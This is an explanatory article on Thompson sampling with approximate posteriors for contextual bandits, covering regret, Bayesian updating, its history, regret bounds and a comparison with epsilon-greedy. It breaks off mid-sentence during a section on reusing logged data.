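# Thompson sampling with neural networks and approximate posteriors

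## Choosing actions while learning their rewards

Thompson sampling is a method for making repeated choices under uncertainty. The learner keeps a probability distribution over possible models of the rewards its actions bring. In each round, it draws one model at random from that distribution, takes the action with the highest expected reward under that model, and updates the distribution with the outcome. William R. Thompson proposed the idea in 1933 for choosing between two medical treatments, and internet companies now use it to pick adverts and recommendations. When the model is a neural network, nobody can compute the exact distribution, so the learner draws from an approximate posterior, a substitute that takes less computation.

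### The contextual bandit

The standard setting for this kind of choice is the contextual bandit. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, described it for the news story on Yahoo's front page. Each visit to the page is one round:

1. A reader arrives, and the learner sees a context: a list of numbers that describe the reader and the candidate stories.
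2. The learner picks one of K candidate stories. Each story is an action (much of the literature says "arm").
3. The reader clicks or does not. A click is a reward of 1, no click a reward of 0. The learner records the context, the action and the reward, and adjusts its future choices.

The learner never observes whether the reader would have clicked on one of the other K − 1 stories. Its data contain only the outcomes of its past choices, unlike in ordinary supervised learning, where every training example comes with the right answer.

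The name "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. A gambler who faces several levers with unknown payouts can learn about a lever only by pulling it. If the context and the list of actions stay the same in every round, the problem is the same as the gambler's and is called a context-free bandit. Using context can help considerably. On a Yahoo log of over 33 million events, the contextual method of Li and colleagues got 12.5% more clicks than a standard method that ignored who was reading. The bandit setting makes one large simplification by assuming that the current choice doesn't affect which contexts appear later.

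### Regret

Write μ(x, a) for the expected reward of action a in context x. If the learner sees context xₜ in round t and takes action aₜ, its cumulative regret over T rounds is

R(T) = Σ ( maxₐ μ(xₜ, a) − μ(xₜ, aₜ) ), summed over t = 1, …, T.

Each term is the gap between the best available expected reward and the expected reward of the chosen action. Because the formula uses expected rewards, a low reward caused by bad luck does not add to regret. This also makes regret hard to measure on a live website, where nobody knows μ. Researchers mostly compute it in simulations or on datasets that list the reward of every action.

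The most important property of R(T) is how fast it grows. If a learner settles on a story that 4% of readers click when another would get 5%, it loses 0.01 clicks per round, or 10,000 clicks over a million rounds and 20,000 over two million. This regret is linear, meaning that the average loss per round does not shrink to zero. Regret is sublinear if R(T)/T does shrink to zero. With a regret of √T, the learner loses only 1,000 clicks over a million rounds, and its average loss keeps falling after that. In the context-free bandit, regret can grow only logarithmically with T, and Li and colleagues cite a proof that this rate is optimal. Two learners with sublinear regret can still have regrets that differ by a large factor over any period that matters to a website.

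### How a greedy learner gets stuck

Greedy choice means training a network on the log to predict the chance of a click for each story, then showing the story with the highest prediction. This method can keep underrating a good story. If a few unlucky rounds make the prediction too low, the site stops showing the story, so the log gains no direct evidence that could correct the prediction. Overrating tends to correct itself, because the site shows the story, readers ignore it, and the prediction falls. The network's weights are shared between stories, so data about other stories can also change the prediction for the underrated one, but not necessarily in the right direction.

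*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example without a neural network. Three actions succeed with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and a greedy learner, which always picks the action with the highest estimate, starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each. By chance it tries the worst action first and succeeds twice. Its estimate for that action rises to 0.75, then approaches the true 0.7 with more data. Because 0.7 is still above 0.5, the learner never tries the other two actions, and it permanently loses an average of 0.2 per round compared with the best action. Over ten thousand simulated runs of a thousand rounds each, the greedy learner's average loss per round did not fall to zero.

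Zhang, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Stage Neural Contextual Bandits for Personalised News Recommendation*, also argue that real news recommenders that only exploit what they know about a reader's interests fall into biased feedback loops, and that their recommendations get worse in the long run. However, Chapelle and Li (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, found that greedy selection did fairly well at choosing adverts, and suggested that the changing contexts forced some exploration by themselves.

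### Priors, posteriors and draws

In the three-action example, an untried action and an action that succeeded in half of a thousand trials both have an estimate of 0.5. Bayesian statistics distinguishes the two cases by giving each unknown quantity a probability distribution instead of a single number.

For one story and one type of reader, each visit is like the toss of a biased coin, with an unknown probability θ of a click. The prior is the distribution over θ before any data. A common choice is Beta(1, 1), which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The Beta distribution has two parameters, α and β, a density proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1−θ)^(β−1), and a mean of α/(α+β). Each click adds 1 to α, and each visit without a click adds 1 to β. The updated distribution is the posterior. Starting from Beta(1, 1), the posterior after 2 clicks in 5 visits is Beta(3, 4), with a mean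 of 0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.17. After 400 clicks in 1,000 visits it is Beta(401, 601), with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.015.

A posterior draw is one value of θ picked at random from this distribution. Successive draws from Beta(3, 4) might be 0.31, 0.62 and 0.45. About 95% of draws from Beta(401, 601) fall between 0.37 and 0.43.

The spread of the posterior measures epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the mean reward, which more data can remove. The noise in single rewards remains however much data the learner collects. Even if the learner knew that θ was exactly 0.4, it could not predict whether the next reader would click, and the standard deviation of a single reward would still be 0.49.

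Thompson sampling draws a plausible click rate, not a plausible click, and Russo and colleagues warn that people often confuse the two. If a learner instead simulated one click or non-click per story and showed the winner, a story with a known rate of 0.4 would beat one with a known rate of 0.6 in 16% of rounds (0.4 × 0.4), not counting ties, and this would continue indefinitely. A learner that draws rates stops showing the worse story once the data have made clear which is better.

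The same recipe covers contexts and richer models. Let θ now stand for all the parameters of a model that predicts rewards, and let D be the log of past contexts, actions and rewards. Bayes' rule gives the posterior

p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) × Πᵢ p(rᵢ | xᵢ, aᵢ, θ).

The learner multiplies the prior probability of each θ by the probability that θ assigns to all the rewards in the log. A single draw from the posterior is an entire model that makes a prediction for every action in any context.

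### Three rules for choosing

With probability 1 − ε, epsilon-greedy takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Otherwise it picks one of the K actions uniformly at random, including actions that are very unlikely to be the best given the data. The designer chooses ε, often a few per cent, and may reduce it over time.

For each action, an upper confidence bound rule computes a predicted reward and a margin wide enough that the true expected reward very probably lies within that distance of the prediction. It then takes the action with the largest sum of prediction and margin. Actions with little data have wide margins, which leads the rule to try them. The rule uses randomness only to break ties.

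In each round, Thompson sampling takes one draw from the posterior, chooses the action that is best under that draw, observes the reward and updates the posterior. With a separate Beta posterior for each story, this means drawing one click rate per story and showing the story with the highest draw. The probability of choosing an action therefore equals the posterior probability that it is the best one, which is why some authors call the method probability matching. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* (2025) still sets out the same loop.

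### From 1933 to the revival

A clinical trial that splits its patients equally until the end keeps giving half of them the worse treatment even after the evidence begins to favor the other. For ethical reasons, Thompson wanted to save some of the "individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment". As Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026) recount in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, he started from success counts for two treatments and a uniform prior, calculated the probability P that one treatment was better, and proposed giving the next patient that treatment with probability P.

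The 1933 paper may not have called for a random choice. In *Celebrating 70* (2012), an interview by Stangl, Inoue and Irony, the biostatistician Don Berry points out that Thompson wrote of fixing the fraction of patients on each treatment until more evidence came in. Randomised clinical trials began only in the 1940s.

In his follow-up paper, *On the Theory of Apportionment*, Thompson (1935) explained that he matched the share of patients to P because this makes the risk of wrongly giving one treatment equal to the risk of wrongly giving the other. To avoid "an enormous amount of calculation", he then built a machine to choose the treatments. He bent the lid of a cardboard box into a triangular tray and put in bearing balls of two colours, one colour per treatment. A treatment with r failures and s successes got r + s + 1 balls. He shook the tray, let the balls line up along the long side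 and read them from the left. The treatment whose (r + 1)th ball appeared first was used next.

If r + s + 1 balls land at random points on a line from 0 to 1, the position of the (r + 1)th follows a Beta(r + 1, s + 1) distribution, which is exactly the posterior for the treatment's failure rate. Using the tray therefore amounted to drawing one failure rate from each treatment's posterior and choosing the treatment with the lower draw. Thompson tested this on imaginary patients, with one treatment that always failed and another that failed half the time. In four runs of 40 patients, the treatment that always failed was given to 5, 9, 7 and 5 patients. With failure rates of 3/4 and 1/2, the worse treatment was given to 23 and 14 patients in two runs of 100.

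Thompson's procedure had little influence for decades. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020), a review of trials that shift patients towards the better treatment as results arrive, describes a large body of good theory but only a few highly influential uses. Berry brought a modified version of Thompson's procedure into cancer trials after moving to the M. D. Anderson cancer centre in 1999. In machine learning, Chapelle and Li still called the method "surprisingly unpopular" in 2011. They suspected that the reason was a lack of theory, since only two papers had attempted an analysis and both showed only that the method eventually converges.

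Interest in Thompson sampling was already returning by then. Russo and colleagues attribute the surge partly to two influential articles that showed how well the method performed. In 2017 they listed Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn, Twitter, Netflix and Adobe among its users.

### Why a network has no exact posterior to draw from

The Beta example is easy because the posterior has the same form as the prior, and updating it means adding 1 to a count. Linear models with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior are nearly as easy, because the posterior over the coefficients is also Gaussian and a matrix formula gives its mean and covariance.

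This shortcut isn't available for a neural network. The prediction depends on the weights through layers of nonlinear functions, so the product of prior and likelihood no longer matches any standard distribution. The product is easy to compute for one setting of the weights, by running the logged data through the network to get the likelihood and multiplying by the prior. But turning the product into probabilities requires its total over all possible settings, which is an integral with as many dimensions as the network has weights. Even for a tiny network with 100 weights, trying ten values for each weight would mean evaluating 10^100 combinations.

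The posterior also has an awkward shape, because swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every prediction unchanged. A single layer of 50 hidden units therefore has about 3 × 10^64 equivalent arrangements, all equally probable under the usual priors. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods avoid computing the integral by moving through the space of weights so that, in the long run, they visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. But a finite run gives only an approximate draw, and in a bandit every new reward changes the target distribution.

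Chapelle and Li had to approximate the posterior even for a much simpler model. They predicted clicks on adverts with logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, but theirs had 2^24 weights, nearly 17 million. They drew each weight independently from its own Gaussian, which is known as a mean-field approximation. This worked well, and their 95% intervals for the click rate contained the true rate 95.1% of the time. The test was easy, though, because they had also simulated the clicks from a logistic regression, so the model had the right form.

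## Why acting on one posterior draw explores

Suppose for now that the learner can draw from the exact posterior, as it can with click counts or a linear model. In each round, it draws one model at random and takes the action with the highest predicted reward under that model. The predictions vary most between draws for actions with little data, so an uncertain action sometimes has the highest prediction, and the learner tries it without needing a separate step for exploring.

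### Probability matching

Write a*(θ, x) for the action with the highest expected reward in context x under model θ. The learner takes one draw from the posterior p(θ | D) and chooses action a exactly when a is best under that draw. The probability of this is

P(choose a) = ∫ 1[a*(θ, x) = a] p(θ | D) dθ,

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The integral adds up the posterior probability of all the models under which a is best. But that total is also the posterior probability that a is the best action, so the two probabilities are equal. This equality is probability matching, and it holds for any model and any prior.

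The learner doesn't need to calculate the probability that each action is best, which requires an integral that is usually intractable for a model with many parameters. If it draws one set of parameters from the posterior and takes the best action under them, it chooses each action with that probability.

All K predictions must come from the same draw. Suppose advert 2 has an unknown expected reward u, with a Gaussian posterior of standard deviation 0.2, and advert 1 has expected reward u + 0.1. Every model in the posterior ranks advert 1 first, so a learner that scores both adverts with a single draw of u always chooses advert 1. A learner that used a separate draw for each advert would show the worse one, advert 2, in 36% of rounds.

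### A worked example

Suppose two actions have independent Gaussian posteriors for their expected rewards. The posterior for action 1 has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The posterior for action 2 has a mean of 0.50 and a larger standard deviation, 0.20, because the learner has tried that action less often.

The draw for action 2 minus the draw for action 1 is Gaussian with a mean of −0.10 and a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.20²) = 0.206. The algorithm chooses action 2 when this difference is positive, or at least 0.485 standard deviations above its mean, which happens in 31% of draws. By probability matching, 31% is also the posterior probability that action 2 is better.

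The chance changes as data come in:

| Situation | Action 1 (mean ± s.d.) | Action 2 (mean ± s.d.) | Chance of choosing action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 ± 0.05 | 0.50 ± 0.20 | 31% |
| Many more trials of action 1 only | 0.60 ± 0.00 | 0.50 ± 0.20 | 31% |
| More trials of action 2, same mean | 0.60 ± 0.05 | 0.50 ± 0.05 | 8% |
| More trials of both, same means | 0.60 ± 0.02 | 0.50 ± 0.02 | 0.02% |
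| More trials of action 2, which does well | 0.60 ± 0.05 | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 92% |

More data about action 1 barely changes the chance of trying action 2. The learner keeps trying action 2 until it has enough data to tell whether that action is better. Each trial with reward noise of variance τ² changes the posterior variance of the tried action's mean reward from σ² to 1/(1/σ² + 1/τ²). If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, reducing action 2's posterior standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.05 takes 94 trials.

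If a third action has a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, its draw beats the draw for action 1 less than once in 100 million rounds. The learner has in effect dropped this action without a set threshold for doing so.

Russo and colleagues give a similar example with counts. One action has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, a second in 400 of 1,000, and a third in 2 of 5. Thompson sampling chooses them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18.

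### No bonus and no schedule

An upper confidence bound rule needs a formula for its margin, commonly √(2 ln t / n), where t is the round and n is the number of times the learner has tried the action. While an action goes untried, its margin grows with t, so the rule eventually tries it again. Thompson sampling has no such term and doesn't use the round number.

Randomness makes this exploration possible. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014) shows why with two actions. The first is known to succeed half the time. The second succeeds with probability 3/4 or 1/4, and the learner assigns probability p to the better case. Any deterministic rule that depends only on p has linear regret in some cases. If the rule picks the first action at some value of p, the learner gains no information, so p stays the same and the rule picks the first action forever. If the rule picks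 the second action at every p above zero, it keeps doing so even after the evidence has shown that the action is bad.

Thompson sampling picks the second action with probability p, so it can't get stuck in this way. Each success triples the odds that the action is good, and each failure divides them by 3. If the action is bad, five more failures than successes cut the odds to 1/243 of their starting value, and the trials become rare. If it is good, the odds rise and the trials become more frequent.

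A more general reason why no bonus is needed comes from Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*. Let U(a) be any upper confidence bound that an analyst could compute from the past data. Let A be the chosen action and A* the best one. Given the data, A and A* have the same distribution, by probability matching, so U(A) and U(A*) have the same average. The expected regret of the round can therefore be split as

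E[μ(A*) − μ(A)] = E[μ(A*) − U(A*)] + E[U(A) − μ(A)].

If the confidence bounds hold, the first part is at most zero, and the second is at most the width of the confidence interval for the action the learner chose. So only uncertainty about the actions the learner tries adds to the bound on regret, and trying them reduces that uncertainty. Because U appears only in the proof and not in the algorithm, the result for Thompson sampling holds for whichever set of bounds is tightest, while the designer of an upper confidence bound rule has to commit to one set.

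*The Tilted Sampling Problem* (Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, 2026) compares the guarantees for upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling. Both contain the same sum of interval widths, plus a term for the chance that the intervals fail. That term is twice as large for Thompson sampling. The guarantee for upper confidence bounds holds for each fixed problem, but the one for Thompson sampling holds only on average over the prior.

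Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, describe the method as a greedy choice with a penalty. For two actions, let x be the expected reward of the next round, which the learner controls through its choice probabilities. Thompson sampling picks the x that minimises

(E[max(θ₁, θ₂)] − x)² + ν x, with ν = Cov(θ₁ − θ₂, sign(θ₁ − θ₂)).

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the unknown expected rewards. The first term alone would make the learner greedy. The penalty ν measures how much uncertainty remains about which action is better, weighted by how much reward a wrong choice would lose, and it pushes x down. The penalty shrinks by itself as the posterior narrows. In the worked example, ν starts at 0.146 and the expected regret of the round is half of that, 0.073. When the standard deviation of action 2 has fallen to 0.05 with the mean unchanged, the expected regret is 0.010. Adjusting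 the penalty by hand is risky, because Qu and colleagues proved that if ν is multiplied by any constant other than 1, then for some priors the learner commits permanently to one action while the other may still be better.

Exploration fades only if one action is better. In simulations with two equally good actions, *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) found that each action's share of the choices still varied widely between runs after 10,000 rounds. This adds no regret, since the actions are equally good, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to run ordinary statistical tests on the data.

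### Mistakes in the drawing step

Small changes to the draw can stop the learner from exploring. One such change is to act on the posterior mean, which is greedy choice. In the worked example, the learner would always take action 1, despite a 31% chance that action 2 is better. Its expected regret under the posterior would be about 0.042 per round for as long as it stayed with action 1. Thompson sampling has a higher expected regret in the first round, 0.073, but it gathers data that reduce the regret in later rounds.

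Another mistake is to draw a noisy reward for each action instead of an expected reward. Russo and colleagues warn against this confusion of clicks with click rates. In the worked example, with noise of standard deviation 0.5, the learner would keep losing 0.044 per round even with unlimited data. If only two actions were compared, even the clearly inferior action with a mean of 0.20 would draw a higher reward than action 1 29% of the time.

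Averaging many draws before choosing is also a mistake, even though it is the right thing to do when the aim is accurate prediction. The average of n independent draws has a standard deviation √n times smaller than that of a single draw, so the learner behaves as if it had much more data than it does. With 10 draws, the chance of choosing action 2 falls from 31% to 6%. With 100 draws, it falls below one in a million, and the learner is effectively greedy.

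### Guarantees for a fixed problem

Frequentist bounds are derived for fixed true expected rewards, with the prior as only a part of the algorithm, so they hold whether or not the prior describes the world well. In *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, Agrawal and Goyal (2011) were the first to prove that the expected regret of Thompson sampling grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds T.

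Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, then proved two sharper bounds. Their setting has no contexts. There are K actions with rewards between 0 and 1, a trial of one action carries no information about the others, and the learner starts from a separate Beta(1, 1) prior for each. For any η between 0 and 1,

E[R(T)] ≤ (1 + η) Σ [Δₐ / d(μₐ, μ*)] ln T + O(K/η²).

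The sum runs over the actions that are not best. Here μ* is the highest expected reward, Δₐ = μ* − μₐ is the gap, and d(μₐ, μ*) = μₐ ln(μₐ/μ*) + (1 − μₐ) ln((1 − μₐ)/(1 − μ*)) measures how easily one can distinguish the two success rates from data. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 a lower limit on the constant in front of ln T for any good algorithm, and the constant here can be made arbitrarily close to that limit.

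With success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the main term is about 4.9 ln T, or 68 lost successes after a million rounds and 71 after two million. The remaining term doesn't grow with T, but its hidden constant depends on the success rates and can be large when they are close.

The other bound is O(√(KT ln T)), with a constant that is the same for every set of expected rewards. No algorithm can do better than order √(KT) in the worst case, so Thompson sampling is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. *Generalized Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling using Fractional Posteriors* (2023) reports that Agrawal and Goyal later reduced the bound to O(√(KT log K)) for a version that draws from Gaussian distributions.

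Their proof shows how the method recovers from an unlucky start. Pick a threshold between the expected rewards of the best action and a worse one, and let p be the probability that the draw for the best action lands above it. When the draw for the worse action is below the threshold, the learner is at most (1 − p)/p times as likely to choose the worse action as the best one. An unlucky start can make p small but never zero, so the best action gets further trials, whereas a greedy learner may never try it again. As the best action is tried more often, the expected value of (1 − p)/p falls exponentially towards zero.

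### The information ratio

Bayesian bounds apply to the average regret over problems drawn from the prior, but they allow any prior and any relationship between the actions. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, derived one by comparing the expected regret in each round with the information gained about which action is best.

They measure uncertainty about the best action A* by its entropy,

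H(A*) = −Σₐ P(a is best) ln P(a is best).

Entropy is zero when the learner is certain and ln K when all K actions are equally likely to be best. The information gain of a round is the expected fall in this entropy. The information ratio is

Γₜ = (expected regret in round t)² / (information gain in round t).

If the ratio is small, the learner can have high expected regret only in rounds where it also expects to learn a lot. In the earlier example, one action succeeds half the time and the other succeeds with probability 3/4 or 1/4. If both cases are equally likely, Thompson sampling chooses wrongly half the time and loses 0.25 when it does, so its expected regret is 0.125. Its information gain is 0.065, and the ratio is 0.125² / 0.065 = 0.24.

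If Γₜ never exceeds some number Γ, the bound follows in a few steps:

1. By definition, the expected regret of round t is the square root of Γₜ times the information gain, so it is at most √Γ times the square root of the gain.
2. The information gains of all rounds together cannot exceed H(A*) on average, because the learner can't remove more uncertainty than it started with.
3. For a fixed total gain, the sum of the square roots is largest when the gain is spread evenly over the T rounds. The total expected regret is therefore at most √(Γ × H(A*) × T).

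It remains to bound the ratio, and this is where probability matching comes in. Thompson sampling chooses action a as often as a is best. Its expected regret is therefore the average, over actions weighted by these probabilities, of how much the expected reward of a would rise if the learner found out that a was best. If that rise is large, rewards from a must look quite different depending on whether a is best, so observing one is informative. For rewards that vary within a range of 1, Russo and Van Roy turned this into the bound Γₜ ≤ K/2. With a finite number of actions,

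E[R(T)] ≤ √(½ × K × H(A*) × T).

For 10 actions that are equally likely to be best and 10,000 rounds, the bound is √(½ × 10 × 2.303 × 10,000) = 339, or 0.034 per round. If the prior instead gives one action a 90% chance of being best and splits the rest evenly among the other nine, the entropy falls to 0.545 and the bound to 165. Under some priors, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least √(KT)/20, which is 16 here, so the upper bound may be quite loose. *A Bit Better?* (2021) removed a factor that grows with √(log K) by measuring information differently.

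When actions are related, trying one also gives information about others. If the expected reward is linear in d features, the information ratio is at most d/2, however many actions there are. With 1,000 actions, 10 features and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is 588, compared with 5,877 if the features are ignored. The entropy of the optimal action can still be large when there are very many actions. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) shows that the learner can still get low regret in this case, because it needs to learn the true parameters only approximately, which takes far less information than learning them exactly.

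Unlike the 2014 analysis, Russo and Van Roy's 2013 confidence-bound argument covers contextual bandits, because it lets the set of available actions change from round to round, and a new context amounts to a new set of actions. For linear models with d features, it gives an expected regret of order d√T ln T.

Thompson sampling can perform badly in some cases even when its average regret over the prior is low. It explores too little in some high-dimensional problems, and a modification called "feel-good" Thompson sampling is meant to correct this. Single runs can also go badly even when the prior is right. Takeno and Iwazaki (2026), in *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization*, studied rewards drawn from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. They proved a lower bound implying that the regret Thompson sampling exceeds with probability δ can grow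 like a power of 1/δ. A company that runs Thompson sampling once, on one website, may care more about this risk than about average regret.

### Where an exact posterior still falls short

Thompson sampling never chooses an action that cannot be the best, even if trying it would reveal a lot. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* gives an extreme example. One of K actions gives a reward of 1, the others give 0, and each is equally likely to be the best. An extra action gives a reward of 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the best action. This reward is at most 1/2, so the extra action cannot be the best, but trying it once reveals which action is. Thompson sampling never tries it and instead tests the other actions one by one. With K = 100, it loses 49.5 in reward on average compared with always choosing the best action, while trying the extra action once and then switching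 to the best action loses less than 1.

The same thing can happen when a website recommends products. Suppose there are n types of customer, each with matching products, and the website shows m products at a time to a customer of unknown type. If the type were known, the best selection would consist entirely of matching products. Each posterior draw specifies one type, so Thompson sampling always shows m products for that type and learns about only one type at a time. Showing products for m different types would test all m at once and identify the customer's type about m times faster.

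In a third example, exactly one of d features matters. Thompson sampling tests one feature at a time and may need d rounds, whereas testing half of the remaining candidates in each round takes log₂ d rounds. For 1,024 features, that is 10 rounds instead of up to 1,024. Information-directed sampling, which the 2014 paper proposes as an alternative, finds this strategy by choosing the action probabilities that minimise the information ratio in each round. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) confirmed the exponential advantage in simulations of a similar problem. However, the learner has to estimate information gains, which takes more than one posterior draw.

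Thompson sampling also does not account for how many rounds are left. In the last round of the worked example, it would still pick action 2 with probability 31%. Compared with picking action 1, this lowers the expected reward by 0.031, and the learner has no later round in which to use what it learns.

The loss is much larger when there are more actions than the learner has time to try. In *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, Russo and Van Roy (2018) consider a huge number of actions with fixed rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. One try reveals an action's reward exactly. Suppose the learner has found an action worth 0.99 and a thousand others are untried. Thompson sampling draws a random value for each untried action, and the highest of these almost certainly exceeds 0.99, so it tries a new action. It keeps doing this and earns only 0.5 per round on average. A learner that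 settles for the first action worth at least 0.99 needs about 100 tries to find one, however many actions there are.

Russo and Van Roy compare Thompson sampling with their variant, which draws a good-enough action from the posterior instead of the best one. They use a discount factor α, which gives a reward t rounds ahead the weight αᵗ. As the number of actions grows without limit, the discounted regret of Thompson sampling approaches 1/(2(1 − α)), while that of the variant stays below 1/√(1 − α). For α = 0.99, Thompson sampling's regret approaches 50 and the variant's is at most 10.

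Thompson sampling has a less obvious weakness when the action with the higher expected reward is also the more uncertain one. If the standard deviations in the worked example are swapped, action 1 has 0.60 ± 0.20 and action 2 has 0.50 ± 0.05. The chance of choosing action 2 is still 31%, because the swap changes neither the means nor the combined spread. But trying action 1 now gives more information as well as a higher expected reward, so there is little reason to choose action 2.

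Qu and colleagues worked out the policy that minimises the sum of squared expected regrets over all future rounds, and compared it with Thompson sampling on a problem with one known and one unknown action. When the unknown action's posterior mean equals the known reward, Thompson sampling tries the unknown action half the time. The optimal policy tries it every time until its posterior mean is more than 0.276 standard deviations below the known reward. Over 20,000 simulated runs, the optimal policy had substantially lower regret than Thompson sampling. However, finding the optimal policy requires looking far ahead, and they could solve for it exactly only when one of the two actions was fully known.

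## How Thompson sampling differs from epsilon-greedy

Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy both use randomness to explore. In Thompson sampling, how often the learner tries an action depends on the data so far, while epsilon-greedy's random choices do not depend on the data.

### Where the random actions go

In the worked example, the posteriors for the three actions are 0.60 ± 0.05, 0.50 ± 0.20 and 0.20 ± 0.05. Thompson sampling tries action 2 in about 31% of rounds and almost never tries action 3. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.05 tries actions 2 and 3 in 1.7% of rounds each. If these estimates are right, over 10,000 rounds epsilon-greedy tries action 3 about 167 times and loses about 67 in reward compared with choosing action 1 in those rounds.

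Epsilon-greedy is also slow to investigate action 2. Reducing action 2's posterior standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.05 takes 94 trials. If actions 1 and 2 are the only candidates, epsilon-greedy needs about 3,800 rounds to make those trials. If the means don't change, Thompson sampling's rate of choosing action 2 falls from 31% to 8% over the same trials, so it needs between 300 and 1,200 rounds.

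### The cost of a constant ε

Suppose a random action earns 0.3 less on average than the best one. With ε = 0.05, epsilon-greedy loses an average of 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 per round to random actions, or 150 over 10,000 rounds and 1,500 over 100,000. Its regret therefore grows linearly with the number of rounds, even if all its greedy choices are perfect. With two actions whose success rates are 0.6 and 0.5, random actions lose 2,500 successes over a million rounds, while the main term in Agrawal and Goyal's bound for Thompson sampling is 68.

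A smaller ε reduces the reward lost to random exploration but makes the model's mistakes harder to correct. With ε = 0.001 and ten actions, epsilon-greedy randomly tries an action that the model underrates once every 10,000 rounds on average.

*Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves that even with a single change in the rewards, the worst-case regret of epsilon-greedy is at least T/8 for every ε. This weakens the case for accepting linear regret in exchange for constant exploration, which can reveal that another action has become better. In the example behind the proof, action 1 is the best at first and then falls 0.5 behind another action. Its average still includes the high rewards from before the change, so the greedy choice remains action 1 for a long time. A larger ε shortens the delay but adds random actions throughout. Thompson sampling is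 no safer here if its posterior assumes fixed rewards, because it may have almost stopped trying the other actions by the time of the change.

### Decaying schedules

The obvious remedy for the linear cost is to reduce ε over time. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed the schedule

εₙ = min(1, cK / (d²n)),

where n is the round, c is a constant and d is a positive number no larger than the gap between the best and second-best expected rewards. For c above about 5, they proved that the probability of choosing any given inferior action in round n is at most about c/(d²n). The sum of 1/n over T rounds is about ln T, so the regret is logarithmic.

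This guarantee depends on knowing the gap, or at least a lower bound on it. If d is too large, ε can fall before the learner has found the best action. If d is half the gap, the learner explores four times as much as it needs to. Even with the right d, the learner may have to explore a lot. With ten actions, a gap of 0.1 and c = 6, the first 6,000 rounds are entirely random, and the total number of random actions stays higher than with a constant ε of 0.05 until about round 690,000. In a contextual bandit, the gap also varies between contexts and can be arbitrarily close to zero, so there may be no valid d.

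Auer and colleagues also ran simulations with two or ten actions over 100,000 rounds. They gave epsilon-greedy the true gap and searched for the best c on each problem. Tuned this way, it almost always beat their upper confidence bound methods (they didn't test Thompson sampling). It did worse on two of the ten-action problems, which they attributed to uniform exploration, since it loses more reward when there are many inferior actions, especially if some are much worse than others. No single value of c worked reasonably well on all seven problems, and on most of them performance fell quickly as c moved away from its best value. A later survey, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), likewise reports that performance degrades quickly unless d is a tight lower bound on the gap.

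A designer who doesn't know the gap can use εₜ = t^(−1/3). According to *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024), this gives a regret of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. The reasoning, for a fixed number of actions, goes like this:

1. After t rounds, the learner has taken about 1.5 × t^(2/3) random actions.
2. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so the estimates are off by roughly t^(−1/3).
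3. A greedy choice in round t therefore loses at most about t^(−1/3), and the random actions add a similar amount on average.
4. Summed over T rounds, this gives a regret of order T^(2/3).

*A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) gives a version of epsilon-greedy whose exploration rate depends on both the round t and the number of actions K, εₜ = (K ln t / t)^(1/3). Over T = 1,000,000 rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while √T is 1,000.

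A better schedule would not close this difference, because it would still fix the amount of exploration in advance. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) includes an exercise to prove that a learner with a fixed exploration phase, which afterwards uses only the data from that phase, cannot beat order T^(2/3) regret in the worst case. To do better, the learner has to adapt its exploration to the rewards it observes. Thompson sampling does this through the posterior, and its worst-case regret bound of order √(KT ln T) holds without knowledge of the gap.

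### Tuning and computing

Thompson sampling has no ε, but the designer still chooses a prior and often a noise level, and both affect how much the learner explores. In a linear model with plenty of data, doubling the assumed standard deviation of the noise doubles the spread of the posterior draws.

The bigger practical difference is that epsilon-greedy needs no estimate of uncertainty. It works with any model that predicts rewards, including an already trained neural network, and the only computation it adds to prediction is drawing a random number each round. Thompson sampling needs a posterior, which can take too much memory or computation even for a linear model. One dataset in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) has 47,236 features and 103 actions. A linear model with separate weights for each action has 4.9 million weights on this dataset, and the exact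 Gaussian posterior would also need a covariance matrix with 2.2 billion entries for each action.

### Reusing the log

Epsilon-greedy gives every action a known minimum probability of ε/K in every context. This makes its log useful for a question that companies often ask, namely how well a different rule would have done on the same visitors. If the log records the probability pₜ with which the learner chose its action aₜ, an analyst can estimate the average reward of a new rule π as

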